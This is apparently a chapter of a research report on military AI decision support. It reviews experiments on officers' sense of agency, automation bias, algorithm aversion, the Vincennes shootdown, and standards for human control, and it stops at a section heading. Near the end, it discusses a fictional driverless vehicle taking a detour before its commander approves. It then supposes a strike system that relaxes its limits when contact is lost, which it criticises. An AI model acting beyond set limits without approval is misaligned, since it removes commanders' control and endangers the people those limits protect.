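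## The sense of agency when a machine advises

Writing on military AI often uses the word "agency" for being able to refuse a target, feeling that approving it was one's own decision, and considering oneself responsible. An officer behind the Minab strike could honestly tell investigators that they had been able to refuse the target and considered themselves responsible, but that approving it had not felt like their own decision. Experiments on people who take advice from machines measure only some of these three things.

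### Choice, feeling and judgement

Officers have the capacity to choose if they have another option, the knowledge to weigh it, and the time and authority to take it. The sense of agency, by contrast, is the experience of being the author of an action and its outcome. Like earlier psychologists, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, divide it into a feeling and a judgement. The feeling is a background experience that people barely notice while their actions go as expected. People make the judgement afterwards, when they think about what happened and decide who caused it or who is responsible.

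People can feel control that they do not have. Didion and colleagues mention that gamblers bet more when they start the bet themselves than when someone else does, although the odds are the same. Conversely, an officer who clicks through a hundred recommendations may feel like a bystander despite having full authority to reject each one.

### Timing a feeling

People tend to overestimate their own control when asked to rate it, so psychologists often use an indirect measure called temporal binding. When someone chooses to press a key and a tone follows, the two events seem closer together in time than they are. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts the original experiments, in which the effect reversed when a magnetic pulse to the brain triggered the movement. Experimenters now usually ask participants to estimate the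 delay between key and tone. If the true delay is 500 milliseconds and a participant guesses 350, the binding is 150 milliseconds. Researchers treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

Psychologists disagree about whether temporal binding measures the sense of agency. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, binding occurs whenever people link a cause with an effect, even in experiments that control for intention. Dewey and Knoblich (2014) note in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* that it can also occur when people watch someone else act. If the critics are right, binding shows that a person believes the key caused the tone, and the key causes the tone whether or not a machine suggested pressing it.

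The method also works only over short delays. Differences in binding can't be detected when the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action, but a missile can take minutes to reach its target. Experiments on simulated attacks therefore measure binding between a keypress and a tone that stands in for the outcome.

### Orders and rank

Experiments on obedience to human orders provide a comparison for soldiers taking advice from software. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, seated two volunteers with a keyboard between them. One could earn a little money by pressing a key that gave the other a painful electric shock, or press a key that gave no shock. In some rounds the volunteer chose freely, and in others an experimenter gave an order. Either key produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the one pressing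 the keys estimated the delay. The two swapped roles halfway through.

The first experiment compared 38 first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students. The civilians showed stronger binding when they chose freely than when they obeyed, but the cadets showed no reliable difference. The results did not depend on whether the orders came from a captain in uniform or a scientist in ordinary clothes. The second experiment tested 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of training, and 27 privates who had served for a similar time. Only the senior cadets showed the civilians' pattern. Caspar and colleagues suggest that routinely following orders weakens soldiers' sense of agency even when they are free to choose, and that officer training, which stresses accountability, restores it.

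The scoring method weakens the first half of that conclusion. The researchers compared each person's estimates with that person's own average, because some people habitually guess high and others low. A cadet who always guesses 300 milliseconds therefore scores about zero in both conditions, as does one who always guesses 400. The scores show that orders made little difference to junior cadets and privates, but they can hardly show whether these soldiers always felt free or always felt ordered.

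Brain recordings, which Caspar and colleagues did not rescale in this way, are better evidence that training matters. The team measured an early electrical response to the tone, which they interpret as a sign of how fully the brain processes an action's outcome. With or without orders, the response was strong in senior cadets (about 11 microvolts) and weaker in privates (7 to 8). The senior cadets also had university degrees, and education can affect this response. But the team thinks education is an unlikely explanation, because junior cadets who chose freely responded about as strongly as senior ones.

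A later brain-imaging study from Caspar's group, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), compared officer cadets with civilians. Following orders weakened binding, both for participants who acted themselves and for those in the role of commander. The study found no reliable difference between cadets and civilians in how brain activity related to binding. The strict statistical thresholds used in brain imaging can miss a modest difference, but the result does not support the idea that military life changes the sense of agency in a general way.

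### Advice in a simulated drone attack

A soldier who obeys orders has only one option, but one who receives advice can still choose whether to follow it. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) studied advice directly in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. Cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. These considerations conflicted in some trials, making the decision morally hard, but did not conflict in two other kinds of trial. The cadets completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

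In the morally hard trials, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions. The experiment used two AIs that leaned in opposite directions, which was a good choice. If it had compared one good adviser with none, any change in the cadets' decisions might have meant only that they had learned something useful. Two opposing advisers cannot both be right about the same situation, so cadets who move towards each of them are responding to more than better information.

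Binding was stronger in the morally hard trials than in the others. This difference is between kinds of decision, not between working with and without an adviser, so it is not evidence that AI strengthens the feeling of agency. The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either the conservative or the aggressive AI, so they were not just looking for someone to share the blame for attacking.

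In an earlier pilot of a similar task, reported in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 Belgian cadets viewed a radar display of 2,500 cells. A hundred light grey cells each stood for ten allied soldiers, and a white cell, when there was one, stood for an enemy. If a cadet left the enemy alone, five allied soldiers would die. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill allies nearby, with a probability that fell from 50 per cent in the closest ring of cells to 10 per cent in the fifth.

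For example, with 20 allies in the second ring, where the risk was 40 per cent, an attack would kill eight of them on average, and holding fire would lose fewer lives. With ten allies in the third ring, where the risk was 30 per cent, an attack would kill three on average, fewer than the five who would die if the cadet held fire. Cadets attacked in 54 per cent of such hard trials and took about 4.6 seconds to decide, twice as long as when an attack carried no risk.

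The software gave three levels of help. The lowest marked the area around the enemy in which allies were at risk. The next added a coloured scale of expected losses, and the highest replaced that scale with a yes-or-no recommendation. After each block, the cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 (none) to 100 (entire). The average fell from 84 with the least help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Even 59 is about four-fifths of the way up the rating scale, so most of the cadets evidently still thought of the decisions as largely theirs. The difference between 72 and 59 was not statistically reliable, so the pilot does not establish that a recommendation lowers the sense of responsibility more than the risk scale does.

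Binding did not change with the level of help. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues, it weakened as automation increased. The results may differ because an autopilot takes over part of the action, while an adviser leaves all of it to the person. The cadet's key produced the tone at every level of help, so binding might have stayed the same even if the cadets felt that the software had made the decision. The sample was also small, and Salatino and colleagues suggest that the three levels may have been too similar.

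The pilot and the 2025 main study gave opposite results for morally hard decisions. In the pilot, binding was weaker in the hard trials (119 milliseconds, against about 146 in the others). The researchers acknowledge that the pilot's program may not have spread the short and long delays evenly across the kinds of trial. If the hard trials included more long delays, the cadets would have given longer estimates, which the scoring would have counted as weaker binding. The 2025 result is therefore the better guide to hard decisions, although it is limited evidence, since it comes from one experiment and the pilot found the opposite. The flaw does not affect the comparison between levels of help, because every block contained the same number of each delay.

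### Four seconds to decide

Officers using a targeting display may have little time to decide, so the same group tested whether time pressure matters. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on a drone attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. The scenarios now included civilians and infrastructure as well as allies. After each decision, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility on the same scale.

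The average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when participants had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. Both differences were statistically reliable but small, and the 6-point drop with AI was much smaller than the 25-point drop in the pilot. The tasks differed in several ways, including when participants gave their ratings. In the pilot they rated a whole block at once, when they may have been thinking about the software in general, whereas here they rated each decision just after seeing its result. The experiment did not measure binding, so it cannot show whether haste changes the feeling of agency.

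*Split-Second Decisions*, which appears to be a fuller account of the same experiment, adds that some of the AI's advice was obviously wrong. Participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when they received it. This is mildly reassuring, but the adjustment depends on noticing the error. The label on the Minab school was not obviously wrong to someone looking only at a target record.

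Five expert officers chose to attack in 20 per cent of the morally demanding situations, according to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*. Participants attacked in about 60 per cent of the hard trials. If both figures refer to the same scenarios, as seems likely, the mostly young participants were about three times as willing to attack as the experts. The lack of real victims cannot explain the gap, because the experts' decisions were hypothetical too. Experience might explain it, which is a reason for caution in applying results from cadets to commanders.

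### Giving orders to a machine

Pressing an attack key is more like a drone operator's work than a commander's, since a commander tells others what to do and waits for the result. Didion and colleagues studied something closer to command in two online experiments, in which members of the public gave a computer an instruction and the computer acted on it.

The first experiment gave 36 participants an abstract task, so the second made it a simple game for 50 people. A participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost-shaped character moved in that direction to gain or lose points. In one condition, the participant chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Participants estimated the delay either between their key press and the voice or between the voice and the movement.

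Binding occurred between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the movement. Participants apparently felt that they had made the computer speak, but not that they had made the character move. Choosing the direction did not affect binding, but it greatly affected how far participants judged that they had caused the movement. Those who had chosen the direction mostly took credit, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly did not.

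The feeling of agency can also be missing when people act through other people. Didion and colleagues modelled their work on an experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which one person prompted another to press a button, and neither person showed binding for the final outcome. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, likewise found a reduced sense of agency both in commanders who had someone else deliver shocks and in the people who obeyed them. Commanders may therefore have lacked an immediate feeling of authorship over distant outcomes long before AI, and relied on judgement instead.

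People can even report more responsibility when a machine, rather than a person, carries out their orders. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, asked 48 participants to decide whether an agent, either a person or a simple robot, should give a victim a shock. In a third condition, participants relayed the experimenter's orders to a human agent. Participants rated their responsibility at an average of 86 per cent when they commanded the robot, 76 per cent when they commanded a person and 56 per cent when they relayed orders. Binding was about the same in all three conditions. Participants may have accepted more responsibility when commanding the robot because it could not share the blame.

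A commander's software can play both roles. When Maven recommends a target, it acts as an adviser, and in Salatino's experiments an adviser lowered stated responsibility. When it passes the approved target to a weapon, it resembles the robot, which raised stated responsibility. Nobody seems to have tested the two roles together. An officer working between them might feel like a commander, or like the participants who relayed someone else's orders.

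Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility should not rely on users' instinctive feelings, and should build in "friction" that makes them stop and reflect. A screen might prompt an officer to write down the reason for approving a target before the order goes out. The experiment supports this conclusion only indirectly, since it did not test friction. The researchers also warn that moving a ghost around a screen may have little bearing on military command.

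### Which kind of agency does AI diminish?

Huelss argues that people will keep only an abstract option to control what machines do. His argument concerns the capacity to choose, which none of these experiments reduced much. The cadets in the pilot always had two keys, could see every allied position for themselves and usually had more time than they needed, so their answers cannot show what happens to officers who never see the evidence behind a recommendation. An officer could also lose much of the real capacity to choose and still show normal binding, because the click would still change something on the screen.

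Other critics are concerned with how responsible soldiers judge themselves to be. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a pessimistic view that soldiers who can blame their technology for mistakes will take less care to avoid them. In Salatino's experiments, participants did report feeling less responsible whenever an AI advised them, but the evidence that people then take less care is mixed. In the pilot, cadets' stated responsibility fell by 25 points as the software gave more help, but the share of trials in which they attacked did not reliably change. In the robot experiment, people who reported more responsibility tended to order fewer shocks. Yet the same participants ordered about 22 of a possible 60 shocks whether they commanded a robot or a person, although they felt more responsible with the robot. Considerate people may both feel more responsible and order fewer shocks,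 in which case making someone feel more responsible would not necessarily reduce the number they order.

A lower responsibility rating can also be accurate rather than evasive. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a vignette experiment in which 300 people read about legal decisions made with varying amounts of AI involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated human responsibility at 5.6 when AI was little involved and 3.9 when it was heavily involved. But the scenarios with more AI also described people with less authority, so the readers may have understood them correctly. Similarly, a cadet who changes a decision because of an AI's advice is right to report its influence. The law may still hold the cadet fully responsible, but the rating scales do not separate influence from blame. Scholars who see agency as distributed between people and machines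 would expect people to report this kind of influence.

Wording can change how people assign responsibility for harm involving an AI, even when the facts stay the same. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which people read that an AI had caused harm. Readers assigned responsibility differently when the AI was described as "Dr. AI", which gave advice, than when it was described as a system that someone used for advice. The wording had less effect on people with experience of such systems. A targeting display that labels a ranking as the AI's recommendation may therefore encourage a different view of who is deciding than one that presents the same ranking as the result of the officer's own search.

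Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what commanders do. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, criticizes most earlier work for using brief encounters and forcing people to choose between two options. A commander who doubts a target can often wait, send another drone or pick a smaller weapon. Volunteers in Caspar's experiments inflicted real but limited pain on someone who had agreed to it, and no one died in Salatino's experiments. Much of the military evidence comes from one academy in Brussels, whose students have learned about the law of war but mostly have not commanded troops in wartime.

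The Australian Army Research Centre also mentions "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for losing the ability to make ethical decisions through lack of practice. An experiment that lasts an hour or two cannot test this claim, which concerns years of use. Even Caspar's study cannot show how any one officer changed, because it compared junior and senior cadets at a single point in time.

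## When officers follow or reject machine advice

An officer who feels fully responsible for a strike can still accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Automation bias is over-reliance on software, and it may have contributed to the Minab strike. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka and other psychologists described two kinds of mistake it can lead to. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as firing at a fuel lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, such as overlooking a launcher that has no symbol on the map. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement.

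Making officers more suspicious of all machine advice can reduce automation bias but increase aversion, while better checking of the evidence can reduce both. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An officer who accepts them all follows 10 wrong ones. If a lecture on automation bias leads the officer to reject one in five at random, the officer follows only 8 wrong ones but rejects 18 right ones, and the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 74. If the officer instead examines the evidence behind each recommendation, catches 8 of the 10 wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2 right ones, the number of correct decisions rises to 96.

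An organisation's practices, as well as individual psychology, can lead officers to trust a machine wrongly. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of the US Patriot missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The organisation operating the missile routinely used the automated settings by default. If a crew trusts the machine because the rules require it, the people who wrote those rules share responsibility for the mistake.

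### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to advice. Their study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing tip and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds, each giving them 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told participants that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. They varied at random whether the advice was right.

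People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer on an algorithm's advice. Their estimated probability of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people who know just enough about AI to overrate their understanding of it. People who were better at the task changed their answers less often, 18 per cent of the time if they got every practice round right and more than 25 per cent if they got none right.

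These figures measure how often people changed their minds, whether they corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. The top of the knowledge scale also had very few people on it, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants fully answered both quiz questions about AI. The share of changes that were corrections is more useful. Among people who did badly in practice, corrections made up only about half of the changes that affected accuracy for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

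### The West Point experiment

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted switching an answer to match wrong AI advice as automation bias, and failing to switch to match right AI advice as algorithm aversion.

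| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The adjusted rates cover only rounds with wrong advice, so they better measure how often wrong advice misleads people. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the cadets were clearly less likely to follow wrong advice.

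The rejection rates are much less informative than they look. The algorithm gave right advice in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers counted 229 rejections of that advice. Cadets could reject right advice only if their first answer was wrong, but they got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, so they are very unlikely to have started with a wrong answer in 229 of the 258 rounds. The count must therefore include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 199 of the 229 counted rejections were agreements, and the cadets rejected about 30 of 59 real corrections, or roughly half.

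The similar rates do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. If the cadets' first answers were right more often than the public's, as they were during practice, then more of the cases counted as cadets rejecting advice were cases where they already agreed with it. The cadets would then have rejected a smaller share of real corrections than the public did. Training can reduce one mistake, accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, without reducing the other, but this experiment is weak evidence of that.

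The comparison also has several confounds. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets but 43 per cent of the public sample, and the cadets received a small amount of course credit for taking part. Perhaps most important, the public got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser that has reportedly been tested extensively, so some of what the researchers counted as bias was sensible given what the participants knew. The adjusted estimates allow for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove that military training caused the difference.

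Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young public sample. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on the description makes sense if it is accurate, but in this experiment the advice was right about half the time regardless of the description. A headquarters that relies on a supplier's test results risks similarly misplaced trust if the tests do not match field conditions.

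Ten rounds are also too few to show what happens after months with a system that is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better detector can therefore make its users worse at catching its remaining mistakes, even if total mistakes fall.

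### Soldiers, targeting displays and stated trust

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military study published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, researchers built a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, contrary to fears of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

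These results are strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically accept whatever a targeting system proposes. But soldiers who reject a strike that would kill many bystanders may be objecting to the strike rather than to the algorithm. Aversion to algorithms would be clearest if people rejected a recommendation from software more often than the same recommendation from a human analyst. Making people more willing to accept recommendations is an improvement only if they accept more of the right ones. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are simplistic or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

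Staff who are averse to machine advice may still approve more strikes if the software proposes more targets. Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision-support systems affect people's responses from how they affect the scale and speed of attacks. For example, a headquarters that rejects 10 per cent of 50 proposed targets approves 45. If software raises the number of proposals to 250 and the staff reject 40 per cent, they approve 150.

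*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in which 81 officer cadets in Australia operated a simulated remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly, which suggests that they did not simply follow or reject the machine's advice.

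The cadets could see the stranger for themselves and had been told that labels might be wrong, which probably encouraged them to trust their eyes. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. In one series of clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera rather than a rifle. The Apache crew in Baghdad had made the same mistake with the journalists' cameras. Software that recognised the cameras could have helped only if the crew had paid attention to it, and correct labels did not detectably help these cadets.

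*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise and left people some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and international oversight increased their trust. In *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), service members generally questioned the value of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy.

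Lushenko argues that such answers contradict the claim that military personnel uncritically defer to machines. They do show that officers have reservations, but the officers were judging descriptions of systems, not deciding whether to follow a system's advice. An officer could sincerely want human control over AI and still, when tired, approve a wrong target that an AI recommended. The survey is therefore better evidence of which systems officers would welcome than of how they would use them.

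### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected the identification.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains no such identification. In his endorsement, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system tracked the airliner, recorded a steady climb and picked up a transponder code in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft use, but a person had to work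 out what the aircraft was. Soon after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, an operator entered it as "unknown-assumed enemy".

About three minutes later, the ship's identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 fighter. A separate indicator had briefly shown a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. But the supervisor had left the indicator pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never linked that code to the airliner, but another crew member labelled the track "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

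In the last minute or so before the launch, a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats also had the altitude on a console but passed on the report without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers, who was also fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

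The crew trusted one machine reading too much and another too little. Relying on the stray military code was close to an error of commission, although the mistake lay in how the supervisor used the indicator. Ignoring the recorded climb resembled algorithm aversion, but nobody seems to have looked at the altitude and decided Aegis was wrong. Navy medical specialists offered a different explanation, "scenario fulfillment". Once crew members believed an F-14 was attacking, stress may have led them to distort or reject information that did not fit.

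The display made the mistake easier to miss. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to read it on a smaller console. One screen showed the 20-nautical-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was inside the corridor but more than three miles from its centre, and Rogers gave its position as one reason for suspicion. He also said that other airliners usually kept to the centre, so the line may only have strengthened a belief he already had.

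The first public account repeated the crew's errors. Crowe said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. When the inquiry's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had shifted from Aegis to its operators. The people who designed the screens also bore some responsibility, because they had decided what the captain could see at a glance. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

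It is uncertain whether better use of Aegis would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought altitude alone was unlikely to have determined the decision, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides noticed that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, but he was under less pressure, partly because its course did not bring it close to his ship.

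### Grounds for doubt

The experiments weaken Huelss's claim that a clean map gives people no reason for doubt, because the participants brought their own doubts. West Point cadets seldom changed their answers to match wrong advice, Israeli personnel resisted a realistic targeting system, and Australian cadets apparently paid little attention to labels. On the Vincennes, one officer stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, and the engagement continued.

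A clean display can still deprive people of good grounds for deciding what to doubt, and the aircraft test offers some support for this narrower claim. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they could see less of the aircraft. The West Point analysis of mistakes left those rounds out because participants could not check the advice by looking, but an officer who sees only a symbol is in a similar position. That officer may be as sceptical as a cadet with a clear view of the aircraft, but will be worse at choosing which symbols to reject.

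None of these experiments tested errors of omission, the kind that a filtered display would cause. Every round of the aircraft test had an aircraft in it, and participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. In the Australian experiment, the clips without labels had no objects marked, so no cadet saw a screen on which software had marked some objects and missed another. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes such omissions from classic automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives the recommended one too much weight. An AI-enabled workflow can also narrow the options before the commander knows there was a choice.

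It is difficult to test how often officers overlook objects that the software missed, partly because good software rarely misses things. If it misses one object in 50, a participant who examines 100 objects will encounter only two misses. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes for ten aircraft, and at that pace 100 objects would take about two hours. Researchers could make the software miss more, but participants might then notice and start searching for themselves, which they would not do with a reliable system. Records from real headquarters are little help because they can show that an officer rejected a recommendation, but they contain no decision about an object the officer never saw.

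A longer exercise could measure the effect by having two groups search the same pictures, which contain 20 launchers. Suppose one group has no software and finds 15 launchers. The other group's software marks 16, and its members find only one of the remaining four. If the unaided group found three of those same four, the software probably made its users less likely to look for launchers it had missed. A commander would still prefer the software, because the group using it found 17 launchers in total. But an enemy who learned which kinds of launcher the software misses could build more of them.

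## How control is divided between commanders and machines

In that exercise, a commander who prefers the software lets it influence which launchers the force attacks and which it overlooks. The commander still gives the order and is responsible for it. How much of the choice the commander keeps depends on what the people using the software know, what they can change and how much time they have.

### From tool to distributed agency

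Armed forces usually describe software as a tool. In this view, the commander directs machines and people to do what each does best. Machines might search thousands of images, for example, while people judge whether an attack is lawful. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, connects this view with lists of human and machine strengths that have influenced engineers since at least the 1970s. Such lists leave out the new work a machine creates when it takes over a job. An analyst who no longer searches the images has to watch for the software's mistakes, and people are poor at watching for rare events.

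Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, prefers the idea of distributed agency. She uses "agency" to mean the capacity to make choices and act. When people and software work together, she argues, this capacity arises from their interaction, and neither alone determines the result. She draws on actor-network theory, a school of science and technology studies that counts "whoever or whatever takes part in the process" as an actor, so software can be an actor without having wishes. An officer who picks one of three weapons for a target makes a real choice, but the software found the target and narrowed the list of weapons, and engineers decided how it would do both.

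Bode places such practices on a spectrum from more human to more machine agency. Her diagram has five unnamed points, so the examples here are this report's own. An analyst who chooses a detector, sets its threshold and opens the images behind its results is near the human end. An officer comparing weapons for a target that software proposed is somewhere in the middle. An air-defence crew with a few seconds to authorise a shot is near the machine end. A practice can also move toward the machine end while the software and rules stay the same, for example if an officer opens every image in the first week and hardly any by the tenth.

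Huelss expects a single "technological agency" to take over both perceiving and deciding. Bode's account fits present systems better. Maven's users switch between algorithms, for example, and people chose the seven phones used to train Skynet to recognise couriers. But Bode also expects time pressure, data overload and automation bias to shift control towards machines, so the two scholars disagree more about how far the change will go than about its direction.

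The spectrum has no unit of measurement, so two observers could place the same headquarters at different points on it. Bode also suggests that machine agency may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets. That is doubtful, because if a detector misses 20 launchers, nobody will nominate them as targets.

### Three standards for human control

A human in the loop may have no real influence, and Bode warns that the person can be "ornamental". Governments and scholars have therefore proposed standards for what the human role should involve.

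Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to a UN expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum. The term has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that recur in earlier definitions. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to do so. The system must be predictable and reliable, and people must be accountable for it from design to retirement.

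The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A department summary adds that those who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and that the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of judgment, so the rule can cover both a missile defence system that fires within seconds and a homing missile that an operator launches at a chosen target. This flexibility also makes it hard to say when a commander has broken the rule.

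Hepworth and colleagues in Australia propose "meaningful human command" instead. They model it on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that requiring close control defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine, and that such control fails anyway once an enemy jams the communications link.

| Standard | What a commander must know | What a commander must be able to do | Time the commander needs |
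|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | How the system behaves, where it fails and what is happening around it | Change its settings, switch it off or stop an attack on a particular target | Enough to understand the information and step in before the system acts |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Enough to use the weapon lawfully and with care | Exercise judgement over the use of force, though not necessarily over each target | No fixed minimum |
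| Meaningful human command | The purpose of the mission, the machine's tested limits and the risks of delegating | Set the purpose and limits, and decide when the machine must report back | Enough to plan the order and answer the machine's reports |

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional rescue. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital, to put concealment before speed, and to report any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour before the commander has replied, and the commander approves once the message arrives.

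The story is meant to show disciplined initiative, but it also exposes a weakness, because the commander's limit stopped applying when the link failed and the commander could do least about it. A better order would have stated what to do if nobody answered. It may be reasonable to let a machine decide to spend a few extra minutes on a forest track, but a strike system that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact could kill people those limits were there to protect.

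The American standard may not cover targeting software, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software connecting sensors to weapons should itself be treated as a weapon system. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, in sections covering military AI as well as autonomous weapons.

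### How many minutes a target gets

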